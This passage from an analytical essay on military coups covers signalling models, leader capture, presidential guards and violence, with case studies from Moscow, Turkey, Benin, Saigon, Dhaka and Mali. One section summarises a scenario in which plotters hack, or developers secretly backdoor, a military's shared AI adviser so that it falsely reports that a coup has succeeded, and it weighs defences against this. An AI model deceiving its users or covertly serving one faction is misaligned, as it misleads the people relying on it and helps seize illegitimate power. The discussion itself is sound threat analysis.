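
where *y* is the government's propaganda, *z* is the opposition's counter-propaganda and εᵢ is random error. Citizens take the signal at face value and attack if it is low enough. Some of them attack whatever they see, and neither leader knows how many. Messages cost money, and the cost grows with the square of the amount.

If θ is below zero or above one, the outcome is already certain, so neither side spends anything on messages.

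The results for governments in between are inconsistent. Lukyanov and Makhmudova write that a government on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition campaigns. But in the one case they solve completely, where a citizen's cost of attacking is half the benefit of success, both sides choose the same positive amount of propaganda. For example, if the opposition's benefit-cost ratio and the precision of the signals are both one, each side chooses about 0.19, and the two campaigns cancel out.

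The model's formula for the government's best effort includes the factor *P*(1 − *P*/2), where *P* is the government's chance of survival. This factor is 0.375 when the odds are even and zero only when *P* is zero. The model therefore supports a narrower claim, that a government keeps talking unless it has no chance of survival.

Officers may read too much into silence, because a government that is certain to survive also has no reason to speak. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a president still in control had only a 40 percent chance of appearing within a few hours, because he felt secure or was busy directing his troops. His silence should then raise the officer's estimate from 50 percent to 60, not 82.

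In the model, citizens receive private signals, so it does not cover public broadcasts. It also assumes that citizens do not allow for bias in those signals. Lukyanov and Makhmudova contrast this with earlier work by Chris Edmond, in which propaganda can deter citizens even though they know that the government slants the news. They also discuss a model by George-Marios Angeletos and colleagues, in which a government's own measures can reveal its weakness and encourage an attack. The Ghanaian government seems to have made that mistake when it begged people not to cooperate with Rawlings.

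### Moscow, August 1991

According to Rabinowitz's summary of Singh, the Soviet plotters of 1991 had the support of all the high-level officers and far more power than Boris Yeltsin's loyalists. They still lost, which is hard to explain if the stronger side wins coups.

According to Orbach, Singh argues that Yeltsin and his allies won the contest over expectations. They persuaded the public, the army and the political establishment that the plotters were decrepit old generals whom nobody supported, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they canceled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterward.

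Orbach calls Yeltsin's campaign misinformation. But if the troops would have refused to attack, Yeltsin was partly telling the truth, and the case is weaker evidence that a side can win by manipulating beliefs. Nobody can know whether the troops would have refused, because the plotters never fully tested whether they would obey. Either way, the plotters had the forces to attack and held back because of what they expected those forces to do.

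### Turkey, July 2016

On July 15, 2016, a faction of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster, TRT, where a newscaster read the plotters' statement. Rumors spread on Twitter that Erdoğan was on a plane over Germany, seeking asylum. Then he appeared on the private channel CNN Türk, speaking through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, all the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and it failed.

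The call mattered because it was broadcast on television. If Erdoğan had only telephoned his commanders one by one, each would have learned that he was free without knowing who else knew. On television he disproved the rumors for everyone at once. Singh said that the plotters failed to shut CNN Türk down until after the call. Rabinowitz lists the channel and the newspaper *Hürriyet* among the outlets the plotters captured, and counts the Turkish coup among several that failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting.

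Singh blamed the failure on the plotters' message. They had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, and more than a week later nobody was entirely sure who had led them. He thought they might have inspired more confidence if they had shown their faces. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if people can credit the broadcast whenever a coup succeeds and find fault with its wording whenever one fails. A fair test would have researchers rate many announcements without knowing how the coups ended.

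Orbach concludes instead that Singh was too quick to dismiss civilians. Singh wrote in his 2014 article that most coups are over before civilians can mobilize, with a few exceptions, and that public opinion has no effect on who wins. Turkey may be one of the exceptions. The crowds could have influenced the outcome by blocking vehicles, as in a battle, or by showing undecided soldiers that the coup was in trouble. The accounts of that night don't distinguish between these two effects.

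### Benin, December 2025

International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) reports that on December 7, 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior military officials in Cotonou. At least eight soldiers then announced on state television that a military committee under Colonel Pascal Tigri had taken over and was dissolving national institutions, according to The Financial Express' *Benin government says armed forces foil coup attempt* (2025). Loyalists regained control the same day, with Nigerian air support and help from French intelligence. The authorities arrested at least 14 people, but Tigri escaped.

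These plotters avoided the main faults that Singh found in Turkey. They showed their faces, named a leader and claimed to have won already. In their statement, quoted by Jamiu (2025) in *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power*, they also complained about the war against militants in the north and the neglect of soldiers killed there. Panic spread among citizens and across West Africa after the announcement, and many feared that another democracy had fallen, according to DW's *With Benin elections near, failed coup shakes democracy* (2025). But the commanders whose support the plotters needed did not join them.

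Loyal forces stopped the coup before Talon addressed the country. His televised address came 12 hours after the first gunfire, according to Al Jazeera's *Benin’s President Patrice Talon says coup attempt thwarted* (2025), and in it he reported that those forces had mobilized and thwarted the attempt. An officer who had taken the president's silence that morning as proof of defeat would have backed the losing side.

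Singh's theory can explain some of this. International IDEA identifies Tigri as a lieutenant colonel, and plotters of that rank usually do badly. The men on screen offered no evidence that other commanders had joined them, whereas in Niger in July 2023, commanders from across the security forces appeared on television to announce the coup. But Nigerian aircraft attacked the plotters in Benin, so the battle view may help explain this case too.

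Expectations did influence Nigeria's decision to intervene. James Barnett, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Jamiu that Nigeria had only a short time to help stop the coup, and that hesitation might have left it with another hostile military government next door. Nigeria had its own reasons to prefer Talon and did not need to wait to see which side Beninese officers would choose. Its intervention resembles the one that Singh thought decisive in Lesotho in 2014, when South Africa sent the prime minister home with an armed police escort.

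### Competing to look like the winner

Orbach concludes from Turkey that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is somewhat dated. Plotters can hardly make a coup look settled by capturing one station in a country with many television channels, websites and social networks. Singh accepted part of this in his WNYC interview, saying that satellite and cable television had complicated the plotters' task.

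Plotters could not always keep rival news out, even in the age of state broadcasting. On July 10, 1971, Moroccan television announced that King Hassan II was dead and proclaimed a republic. French television, citing Morocco's news agency, reported that he was alive, according to Dawn's *Morocco coup reports* (2021). The king had survived, and he remained in power.

Orbach answers his own objection by arguing that neither side needs a media monopoly. In Moscow neither side could silence the other, and the one that handled the media better won. He expects future plotters to recruit allies in the media before they act, spread their version through proxies at home and abroad, and make the other side's news look fake. Coups would then resemble election campaigns in their methods more than Singh allows, but the officers watching would still be trying to guess the winner.

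Having more channels does not guarantee that officers will know what their colleagues have seen. Singh noted that Twitter spreads information quickly but privately. He thought social media would matter more in coups as it came closer to broadcasting, which reaches a very large audience in a short time and creates common knowledge. Evidence that is hard to fake and that everyone sees therefore remains valuable to both sides, whether it is a president speaking live or a captured president's filmed resignation.

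### Compromised advice and fabricated videos

Artificial intelligence could let plotters influence officers without a broadcast. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a scenario in which a military still has human soldiers but has come to rely on AI for strategic advice. Most personnel use the same system because it is better than its competitors. A group of high-ranking officials decides that the civilian government is endangering national security, and some of them use the most advanced hacking tools to break into the system. It then tells all military personnel at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. The plotters occupy key buildings and meet no serious opposition from within the military. The same could happen without hacking if the developers had secretly built the system to serve one person.

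This message has an advantage over a broadcast because it comes from an adviser that officers trust, whereas they would discount a claim by the plotters. Its disadvantage is that each officer receives it privately, as with a telephone call. But an officer who knows that nearly everyone uses the same system can infer that his colleagues have received the same advice. If he calls one of them to check, the colleague will confirm it because he heard it from the same source, so two reports that seem independent would share the same error.

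Forethought recommends that governments obtain AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help if officers compared the systems' answers, since a contradiction would be a warning. Having several providers is not enough, because the military in the scenario has them too and most of its personnel still choose the same one. Officers who knew that such an attack was possible might also distrust any sudden advice to support a coup, though each would have to wonder whether the others were as cautious. The scenario is an illustration and has no historical precedent. A weapon lock would not stop its central step, a false report, because that step doesn't involve firing a weapon.

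False news of coups already circulates. News Verifier Africa's *Smoke and Mirrors* describes fabricated videos and posts claiming that soldiers were seizing key institutions in Ivory Coast, where no takeover had occurred. The claim spread quickly on TikTok and other platforms. After Niger's 2023 coup, social media users shared manipulated videos and misleading audio that exaggerated popular support for the junta.

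The Ivorian videos did not bring down the government. Officers there could see that nothing was happening in their own barracks, and no plotters were ready to exploit the confusion. A fabricated video would be more dangerous during a real coup, when officers already know that some units have moved and they are trying to find out how many. It could show a respected general joining the plotters, and his denial might come too late.

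Forgery also gives people a reason to reject genuine evidence. Erdoğan's call worked because viewers accepted that they were seeing the president and that he was free. Today, plotters could say that such a call was computer-generated. If officers stopped trusting recordings altogether, plotters would probably be hurt more than the government, because an officer with no reliable news has little reason to stop obeying his usual commanders. He would pay more attention to things he could check in person, such as whose vehicles were outside the ministry.

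## Occupying places and capturing the leader

Soldiers who occupy a building or arrest an official can help a coup by denying the government something it needs, such as a transmitter or a president who can give orders. They can also delay troops coming to the government's rescue and show everyone else that the plotters are in control.

Many targets offer more than one of these advantages. Plotters who hold an airport can keep the government's aircraft from taking off and reinforcements from landing, and officers who hear about it may conclude that the capital has fallen. A parliament building has little military value, so taking it mostly helps plotters look as if they are in control, though any legislators inside become hostages.

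The effects can also occur separately. A roadblock delays a relief column even if nobody else hears about it. A photograph of soldiers at the president's desk may persuade officers hundreds of miles away to stop resisting, without physically delaying anyone.

### How Luttwak and Singh interpret an occupation

The battle view of coups owes most to Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook. Quinlivan (1999), who studied how rulers protect themselves, quotes the handbook's definition of a coup, in which plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to displace the government from its control of the rest. Quinlivan adds that this is much more ambitious than assassinating a leader, because the plotters want power for themselves.

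In a January 2022 interview with Jon Baskin, Luttwak said that a coup has to provide "the physical means of control". He called coups a mechanical process that governments can block by mechanical means, for example by stationing their most mobile units far from the capital. On this view, plotters occupy an airport to stop loyalist troops from landing and arrest a president to stop him from giving orders.

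Singh would treat the plotters' hold on the same airport as a public signal that they were strong enough to take it and that nobody had taken it back. The occupation could then decide the coup even if no loyalist aircraft was going to land there.

The two accounts make different predictions when an occupation has practical value or an audience, but not both. Luttwak's reasoning implies that a roadblock helps plotters even if other garrisons never hear of it, while Singh's implies that an unnoticed roadblock helps much less. Singh's reasoning gives more value than Luttwak's to seizing a famous building with no military use. Real cases seldom separate the two effects, because news usually spreads soon after soldiers arrive.

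Luttwak's account also depends partly on belief. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, by the political scientist Austin Matthews (2025), summarizes Luttwak as arguing that plotters seize important points in a capital to convince loyalists that they can't stop the coup. Luttwak also told Baskin that anyone who seized the White House and began telephoning orders would fail, because people would ignore a caller they didn't recognize as elected. He therefore disagrees with Singh mostly about how much of a coup's success comes from physical control and how much from the impression it makes.

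### Matthews's study of 387 attempts

Luttwak thought plotters should prioritize capturing the leader over taking any building. Matthews tested whether coups succeed more often when plotters do this. He started from Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts, removed a few self-coups and corrected one case listed under the wrong country. This left 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded.

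He kept Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule for success, so a coup can count as successful while the old leader is still free, or as failed after the plotters have arrested him.

Matthews used news reports, biographies and histories to find out what happened to each leader. He counted a leader as captured if the sources agreed that the plotters had detained him at some point during the attempt, even if he later escaped or they killed him in detention. He did not count leaders who were trapped inside a defended building but remained free to act. By these rules Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the Soviet plotters detained in 1991, would count as captured even though their coup failed.

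Matthews then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. He controlled for whether a general led the coup, which he treated as a rough measure of how well the plotters had planned it. He also controlled for democracy, military spending per soldier, the size of the armed forces, income per person, economic growth, a revolution in the previous three years, the time since the last coup, and the Cold War. One version added the number of armed bodies the government kept outside the military's command.

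With the other factors at their median values, plotters' estimated chance of success in the model is about 84 percent if they capture the leader and 25.2 percent if they don't. The main results held up in nearly all of Matthews's further checks, which included comparing attempts within the same country and using a different list of coups.

### How much presidential guards help

Matthews also asked whether presidential guards, the small, elite units that protect the ruler and other senior figures, prevent plotters from capturing leaders. He counted only guards stationed in the capital and organized outside the regular military's chain of command. A general who joins a plot can order regular soldiers to stand aside, but he can't give that order to an independent guard.

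The model's predicted chance of capturing the leader is 55.6 percent without a guard and 28.1 percent with one. Generals are better than other plotters at capturing leaders, but a guard still lowers their predicted chance from about 69 percent to 39 percent.

If both relationships are causal and guards affect the outcome only by preventing capture, we can combine these figures with the success rates to estimate how much a guard protects a government. Without a guard, the plotters' chance of success would be 0.556 × 84 + 0.444 × 25.2, or about 58 percent. With one, it would be 0.281 × 84 + 0.719 × 25.2, or about 42 percent. Halving the chance of capture would therefore lower the plotters' chance of success by only about 16 percentage points, because some coups succeed without capturing the leader and others fail despite capturing him.

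The number of armed bodies outside the military's command had no significant relationship with coup success in Matthews's model. He inferred that having a force specialized in protecting the leader may matter more than having many forces. But the model held the leader's capture constant, so if additional forces help a government mainly by preventing that capture, the model would miss their contribution.

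The estimates for guards exclude coups in which the guard itself took part, which makes sense for measuring how well a loyal guard protects a leader. But a ruler deciding whether to create a guard also has to consider whether it will stay loyal. Niger's presidential guard carried out the coup of July 2023. The next day, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), Major General Prince C. Johnson III, the chief of staff of Liberia's armed forces, urged governments in the region to limit the power of such units.

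Presidential guards do not seem to make coup attempts more common in general. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the political scientist Erica De Bruin found no significant relationship between creating a presidential guard and a coup attempt in the following year. That finding does not rule out a higher risk in later years, such as when a guard has been in place for a decade.

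### Saigon, 1960

Matthews illustrates the value of a guard by comparing Presidents Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and Sheikh Mujibur Rahman (Mujib) of Bangladesh. Diem had an independent presidential guard and survived the coup attempt of November 1960. Mujib had none, and soldiers killed him in August 1975.

*Telegram From the Ambassador in Vietnam (Durbrow) to the Department of State* (1960) reports that paratroopers began seizing government buildings in Saigon at about 3:30 a.m. on November 11. They also fired on the presidential palace. The guards inside, probably no more than 60, drove back the first assault. The plotters reportedly held the airport and had roadblocks at some points in the city, but Diem was still free and could ask for help. At 9:40 a.m. Radio Saigon began repeating his recorded call for tanks and infantry from outside the capital. By about noon the plotters controlled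 the station and were broadcasting their own statement.

Heavy firing around the palace stopped at about 10:30, and the two sides began to negotiate while the plotters claimed on the radio that Diem had surrendered. In a later telegram with the same title, Durbrow reported early indications that Diem had agreed to become a figurehead under a government of generals. He drafted a public statement welcoming the new government, to use if he received confirmation, and the State Department approved the idea. The plotters had not captured Diem, but they had nearly persuaded the United States that they had won.

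But Diem had been playing for time. Loyal troops reached the palace on November 12 and defeated the plotters in fighting that killed about 400 people, many of them civilians. Some units in the capital that had joined the coup changed sides again when they saw that Diem was winning.

Matthews gives the guard much of the credit for Diem's survival, and the guard did prevent a quick capture. But the plotters also chose to hold back. One of their leaders, Colonel Nguyen Chanh Thi, wanted to storm the palace or use artillery. Another, Lieutenant Colonel Vuong Van Dong, feared that an attack would kill Diem, whom he still considered the best available leader. A few dozen guards might not have stopped plotters who were willing to kill the president.

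The tanks outside the palace were also a poor guide for officers trying to judge who was winning. A government minister told Durbrow that the armor Diem had summoned was arriving, while Thi reportedly said tanks from the same town had agreed to support the coup. Durbrow thought each side had some of the armored vehicles near the palace. Some loyalist troops got through the plotters' lines by pretending to support the coup.

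### Dhaka, 1975

On August 15, 1975, two army units led by junior officers attacked Mujib's house and other targets in Dhaka. Mujib telephoned for help as the soldiers closed in, according to The Daily Star's *When Caesar died . . . and with him all the tribunes*. Diem had also called for help, and his guard gave it a day to arrive, but Mujib's attackers reached him almost at once.

Mujib had prepared for trouble with the army by building up a militia of 30,000, the Jatiya Rakkhi Bahini, but he had not created a presidential guard, and regular soldiers protected his house. The Business Standard's *Brutal killings and appalling inaction* reports that these soldiers came from an artillery regiment where two of the attackers had been officers. The soldiers recognized their former superiors, became confused and let the attackers in. This supports Matthews's emphasis on independence from the military,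 since the house was guarded, but by men with ties to the plotters.

The militia could not rescue or avenge Mujib. Its director was abroad, and another force kept the militia's weapons in its depot and turned the militia's men away when they came to collect them. The plotters had also sent tanks toward the militia's headquarters. Major Farook Rahman, who led the tanks, told officers at about midday that the tanks had no ammunition for their guns. *15 August 1975 Bangladeshi coup d'état* gives a slightly different account, in which the 28 tanks had machine-gun bullets but no shells.

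In either case, the tanks were far less dangerous than they looked, and The Business Standard credits them and some artillery with deterring both the army and the militia. This suggests that armed machines can be useful to plotters even when their main weapons can't fire. The case is weaker evidence about machines with a weapon lock, because the officers who saw the tanks had no reason to think the guns were empty, whereas everyone might know about a lock. It is also weaker because the plotters had just killed the president, so nobody could doubt they were willing to shoot.

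Another article in The Business Standard reports that nearly five hours passed without organized resistance, after which senior officers and the militia pledged loyalty to the new president. Singh's theory could explain this, since each commander could see that nobody else was resisting, but many officers may simply have been content to see Mujib go. If commanders held back because nobody else was resisting, Farook's admission about the ammunition should have encouraged the army to act. Instead, the army ordered shells for his tanks, and many officers congratulated him. Some soldiers had celebrated the news of Mujib's death, and Farook later claimed that the army's deputy chief had known of the plan since March.

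The army chief later said he had ordered three battalions to confront the plotters, but the brigade commander who should have sent them said he never received the order. We can't tell, then, how much of the army's inaction came from fear, sympathy or confusion. In November 1975, the same tank soldiers took off their uniforms and fled when infantry units prepared to attack them, so the army was probably strong enough to defeat them in August.

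The coups in Saigon and Dhaka differ in too many ways to show the effect of a guard alone. Diem faced plotters who hesitated to kill him, and he had loyal divisions outside the capital. Mujib's attackers did not hesitate, and his death left his supporters with nobody to rescue. A guard might have given Mujib time to call the army, but that would have helped only if the army had been willing to come.

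### Mali, 2020

In Mali, the plotters captured the president alive, and he announced his resignation himself. On August 18, 2020, soldiers took up arms at a base in Kati, about 15 kilometers from the capital, Bamako. They surrounded President Ibrahim Boubacar Keita's private residence and fired into the air before detaining him, according to DW's *Mali's president resigns after military mutiny* (2020). Reuters' *Mali president resigns after detention by military, deepening crisis* (2020) reported that he resigned on state television hours later, saying he wanted no blood spilled to keep him in power.

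Keita was clearly speaking under pressure, and he asked on air whether he really had a choice. Matthews argues that a resignation can demoralize loyalists even when it is obviously forced, because it shows that the government couldn't protect its leader.

When Keita resigned, he also dissolved his government and parliament, so a commander who wanted to resist no longer had a functioning government to defend. The plotters were holding the prime minister too, who might otherwise have taken charge.

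Matthews notes that Mali's National Guard protected foreign embassies but otherwise stayed out of the coup. Its officers may have decided that Keita could not stay in power, or the force may have stood aside because it had lost its commander. DW reported that soldiers had also arrested the National Guard's chief of staff. Keita's position was weak in any case. Protesters had been demanding his resignation since June, and crowds in Bamako cheered the soldiers.

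Matthews describes a similar reaction in the Dominican Republic in 1965, when plotters arrested President Donald Reid Cabral and most of the armed forces remained passive. Members of the National Police, which was supposed to counterbalance the military, either joined the plotters or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. Matthews thinks they saw the president's fall as inevitable. He also points out that the president, once arrested, could no longer call for foreign help.

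### Whether capture causes success

Matthews found that plotters who capture the leader usually win. The strength of the plot may explain some of this. Plotters with good information, loyal troops and friends inside the palace are more likely to reach the leader, and they would also be more likely to win if he escaped.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 4,000 coup attempts, half by strong plotters and half by weak ones. Strong plotters capture the leader 90 percent of the time and win 95 percent of the time. Weak plotters capture him 15 percent of the time and win 17 percent of the time. Suppose also that, within each group, capturing the leader doesn't change the chance of winning.

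| | Leader captured | Leader not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Strong plots | 1,710 wins in 1,800 attempts | 190 wins in 200 attempts |
| Weak plots | 51 wins in 300 attempts | 289 wins in 1,700 attempts |
| All plots | 1,761 wins in 2,100 attempts (84%) | 479 wins in 1,900 attempts (25%) |

The bottom row matches Matthews's predicted success rates, even though capture has no effect in this example. Controlling for plot strength would show that capture has no effect, but researchers can't observe strength directly. Matthews's control for whether a general led the coup is only a partial substitute.

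The example needs an extreme gap between strong and weak plots. Albrecht and colleagues found a much smaller one, with elite officers succeeding 76 percent of the time and combat officers 29 percent. If plots differed by only that much and capture made no difference, plotters who captured the leader could not win more than 76 percent of the time, even if all of them were elite officers. Either plots differ much more than these categories suggest or capture helps. Capture probably does help, but by less than the full gap of 59 percentage points.

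Another difficulty is that Matthews did not distinguish early captures from late ones. A president whose guards give him up after the army has changed sides counts the same as one whom soldiers seize in the first hour, even though the plotters made the late capture because they were already winning.

Plotters can also choose whether to act. Capozza's argument about acceptable odds implies that those who face a presidential guard may go ahead only if they expect to get past it. The attempts in the data would then be the ones that guards were least able to stop, and guards would protect leaders better than the figures suggest. Matthews tried to correct for this by modeling the decision to launch a coup together with its result, and found much the same relationship. His correction does not account for unobserved differences in strength among the plots that went ahead.

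### Separating the signal from the practical effect

Even if capture does cause success, we can't tell from Matthews's figures whether Luttwak or Singh has the better explanation. A president in custody can't command his troops, and other officers also take his capture as a sign that he is losing. Matthews recorded capture as a single event, so the figures don't separate these two effects.

Researchers could test Singh's explanation against Luttwak's by recording when plotters detained the leader, when the news reached each garrison and when each commander chose a side. If commanders changed sides only after hearing the news, that would support Singh. If loyalist resistance collapsed before anyone had heard, because orders had stopped coming, that would support Luttwak. Interviews like those Singh conducted in Ghana could help establish what each commander knew at the time.

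False reports of a capture offer another test, because they can have its signaling effect without its practical effect. While Diem was still free to summon troops, the Saigon plotters claimed that he had surrendered. If such claims won over about as many units as real captures did, the signal would explain most of a capture's effect. Researchers would need to find out whether officers believed each claim. They could also compare these cases with captures that plotters kept secret.

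To find out whether capturing the leader matters, researchers could study leaders who escaped by luck. During the attack on Diem's palace, machine-gun fire hit his bed a few minutes after he had got up, and the time he woke had nothing to do with the plotters' strength. Comparing similar near misses with cases in which the leader was less lucky would come closer to isolating the leader's own importance. Trips abroad are less useful because plotters can wait for the leader to leave. Matthews also suggests collecting data on airports and broadcasting stations, since nobody yet knows whether holding them matters more or less than holding the leader.

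## How often coups turn violent, and why

De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, gathered figures on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half were deadly. Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that coups are rarely bloody and usually involve few casualties. De Bruin's finding makes it hard to defend the claim that coups are rarely bloody, but they could still usually involve few casualties.

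Dividing coup attempts into deadly and bloodless can't settle this, because the deadly category includes very different events. In Togo in January 1963, soldiers killed President Sylvanus Olympio and, by one count, nobody else. A failed attempt in Kenya in August 1982 left 159 people dead.

### How many people die

The figures for Togo and Kenya come from Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, which lists deaths in coup attempts across Africa, except in Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. It has 206 cases, not counting plots that never became open attempts.

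| Deaths | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 46 | 79 |
| 1 to 9 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 to 24 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 to 99 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 100 or more | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Some casualties, number unknown | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| No information | 22 | 11 | 33 |

People died in 46 to 62 percent of all the attempts, depending on how many of the 33 attempts without information were deadly. The low end, which assumes that none were, is close to De Bruin's worldwide figure. Of the 76 deadly attempts with a known toll, half killed 13 people or fewer.

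The largest death tolls include many people who did not die in fighting between plotters and loyalists. Marshall gives 150,000 deaths for the failed attempt in Burundi in October 1993, which is plausible only if it includes the ethnic massacres that followed the murder of President Melchior Ndadaye. Small tolls can also mislead, because in the worldwide version of the data, Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, count ousted leaders and plotters whom the winners executed afterward. An attempt in which no one fired a shot can therefore be recorded as deadly if a court later had two officers executed.

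### Why both sides hold back

Officers dislike fighting their own army. De Bruin reports in *Coups, protests, and violence* that the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana were "emphatic" about avoiding what they called unnecessary violence. She also cites Alfred Stepan, a scholar of the Brazilian military, who found that the need to avoid bloodshed was a recurring theme in Brazil's coups.

Plotters also have practical reasons for restraint. They need the rest of the armed forces to accept them, and a battalion is less likely to accept plotters who have just killed some of its men. De Bruin points out that even officers who want the coup to succeed may worry that fighting inside the military will damage its cohesion and morale. Those officers will have to serve in that military afterward, and the plotters will need it to govern.

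Gunfire also undermines the plotters' claim to have won, because officers who hear fighting near the palace know that somebody is still resisting. Loyalists lose less from audible fighting because it shows that the government has not yet fallen. A small guard that keeps shooting can therefore help the government even if it has no chance of driving the plotters off.

Sutton thinks Singh's theory depends too heavily on this restraint. He reads it as assuming that both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the military than about their own interests and political beliefs. But the theory can work with a weaker assumption. The commander in the ten-unit example joins the likely winner because he fears being punished for backing the loser, and he would do the same if he cared nothing for other soldiers' lives. Sutton's objection is stronger against the prediction that coups will be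 peaceful, since a faction that would rather fight than lose can start a battle even if everyone else wants to avoid one.

Ghana's record suggests that even officers who value restraint may find some violence necessary. Marshall lists ten coup attempts there between 1966 and 1983, and six of them were deadly. The 1966 coup killed 27 people, and 50 died when Rawlings's supporters took power at the end of 1981.

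### Which coups are bloodier

De Bruin found that coups against military regimes are less violent than those against civilian dictatorships. She gives three reasons, all concerning the ruler's decision to resist. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, so they are less likely to fight when they are bound to lose. They are more sensitive to the downsides of using violence to suppress a coup. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other dictators, so they have less reason to fight to keep it.

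An example with invented numbers shows how much the last reason could matter. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100, being defeated after a fight at −100, and giving up at once at *g*. He will fight if his chance of winning is above 0.5 + *g*/200. A general who expects a comfortable retirement might put *g* at 40, so he fights only if his chance is above 70 percent. A civilian dictator who expects prison might put it at −60, so he fights if his chance is above 20 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance of beating the plotters, the general leaves and the civilian orders his guards to shoot.

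In De Bruin's data, coups led by senior officers involve less bloodshed than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. According to a War on the Rocks review of his book, Singh similarly holds that coups from the middle and lower ranks are more likely to lead to bloodshed and civil war. Senior officers can often arrange the result beforehand. If they coordinate well enough, they can announce that they have taken power without visibly moving troops, according to a passage from De Bruin's 2020 book quoted in The Strategy Bridge. A captain can't do this, and has to get past guards and arrest his own superiors, any of whom may resist.

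Bolivia in November 2019 is close to the extreme case of a coup without violence. President Evo Morales resigned after the military publicly pressured him, and no force was involved. People still dispute whether to call this a coup, but De Bruin thinks it had many of the hallmarks of one.

Coups against military regimes may be less violent partly because senior officers lead more of them, since members of a junta are well placed to overthrow its leader.

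Counterbalancing means keeping armed bodies outside the regular military's command so that they can resist a coup. According to Hamilton College's summary of De Bruin's earlier research, counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may fear that the plotters would disband it. De Bruin found that coups against rulers who counterbalance are no more violent than other coups, even though more resistance would be expected to cause more deaths. But De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that having several security forces makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

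These results can all be true. Some plotters may give up quickly when they see an armed force opposing them, which would save lives and offset the deaths in attempts where the two sides fight. Civil war also rarely follows a coup attempt, with or without a counterweight. If it followed 2 percent of attempts against rulers without a counterweight and 6 percent of attempts against rulers with one, the danger would triple, but the share of deadly attempts would rise by at most four percentage points. A study of 377 attempts could easily miss a difference that small. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin illustrates the danger with the Dominican Republic, where a 1963 coup was bloodless and a 1965 coup led to civil war.

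### Whether bloodshed makes coups fail

Failed coups seem to be bloodier than successful ones. *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* describes the region's 43 failed coups in that period as "often-bloody" but does not apply the phrase to the 44 successful ones. In Marshall's data, which cover most of Africa, 60 percent of failed coups and 44 percent of successful ones had casualties, excluding attempts with no casualty information.

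This gap is uncertain because information is missing for 22 of the 81 successes but only 11 of the 125 failures. If all of those attempts were bloodless, 54 percent of failures and 32 percent of successes were deadly. If all of them were deadly, the shares are 63 and 59 percent, and the gap almost disappears. Executions after the event could also inflate the figure for failures, because plotters who lose are the most likely to be executed.

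Rank could account for much of what remains, if junior plotters are more likely both to kill people and to lose. Albrecht and colleagues recorded 286 attempts by combat officers and 191 by elite officers, and the elite officers succeeded far more often. If people died in 60 percent of the combat officers' attempts and 30 percent of the elite officers' attempts, and deaths had no effect on who won, then 55 percent of failures and 41 percent of successes would be deadly. That is nearly the same gap as in the African data. Overall, 48 percent of attempts would be deadly, in line with De Bruin's "just under half".

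In the African figures, plotters succeeded in 42 percent of the attempts with no deaths, 19 percent of those with one to nine, and 36 percent of those with ten or more. If bloodshed itself turned the army against plotters, we would expect the bloodiest attempts to fail most often. The attempts with one to nine deaths did, which would make sense if many of them were feeble and loyalists quickly crushed them. The numbers are small, though, and some of the larger tolls include killings that took place after the outcome was clear.

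Individual cases are also mixed. Plotters who stopped short of an all-out attack lost in Saigon in 1960 and Moscow in 1991, while the officers who took power in Dhaka in 1975 began by killing the president.

News of deaths should therefore change an officer's mind only a little. The commander in the ten-unit example joins the plotters if he puts their chance of winning above 55 percent. If he relied on the African record, news of deaths would bring him back to the government's side only if his estimate had been between 55 and about 62 percent. Bloodshed probably loses plotters some support, but it seems to be associated with failure mostly because it occurs in attempts where the plotters are weak or their opponents are determined.

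### Killing after plotters have won

In Myanmar, nearly all of the killing came after the coup. On February 1, 2021, the army detained the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, and took power within hours with almost no violence. Huge protests followed, and within two months soldiers and police had killed hundreds of people. Armed resistance to the new regime later grew into a civil war. A study that counted deaths only until the army took control would classify the coup as peaceful.

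De Bruin explained this kind of change in writing about Bolivia in 2019. During a coup, plotters hold back because violence would divide the armed forces. Once senior officers accept the new rulers, the regime's remaining opponents are usually civilians, and shooting at them may seem less likely to divide the military than shooting at other soldiers. New rulers also have little time to consolidate power and deter challengers. In Bolivia, security forces fired on Morales's supporters near Cochabamba after he resigned. His successor, Jeanine Añez, signed a decree protecting soldiers and police from prosecution for what they did to maintain public order.

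Repression does not follow every coup. De Bruin writes that since the end of the Cold War, it has tended to decline after coups that lead to more democratic government and to become more likely after those that create new dictatorships. *Differences Matter*, a study of coups from 1960 to 2010, found that governments showed less respect for physical integrity rights, which include freedom from torture and political killing, after non-democratic regimes overthrew democracies, though the effect faded over time. Civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military ones in the year after they took power.

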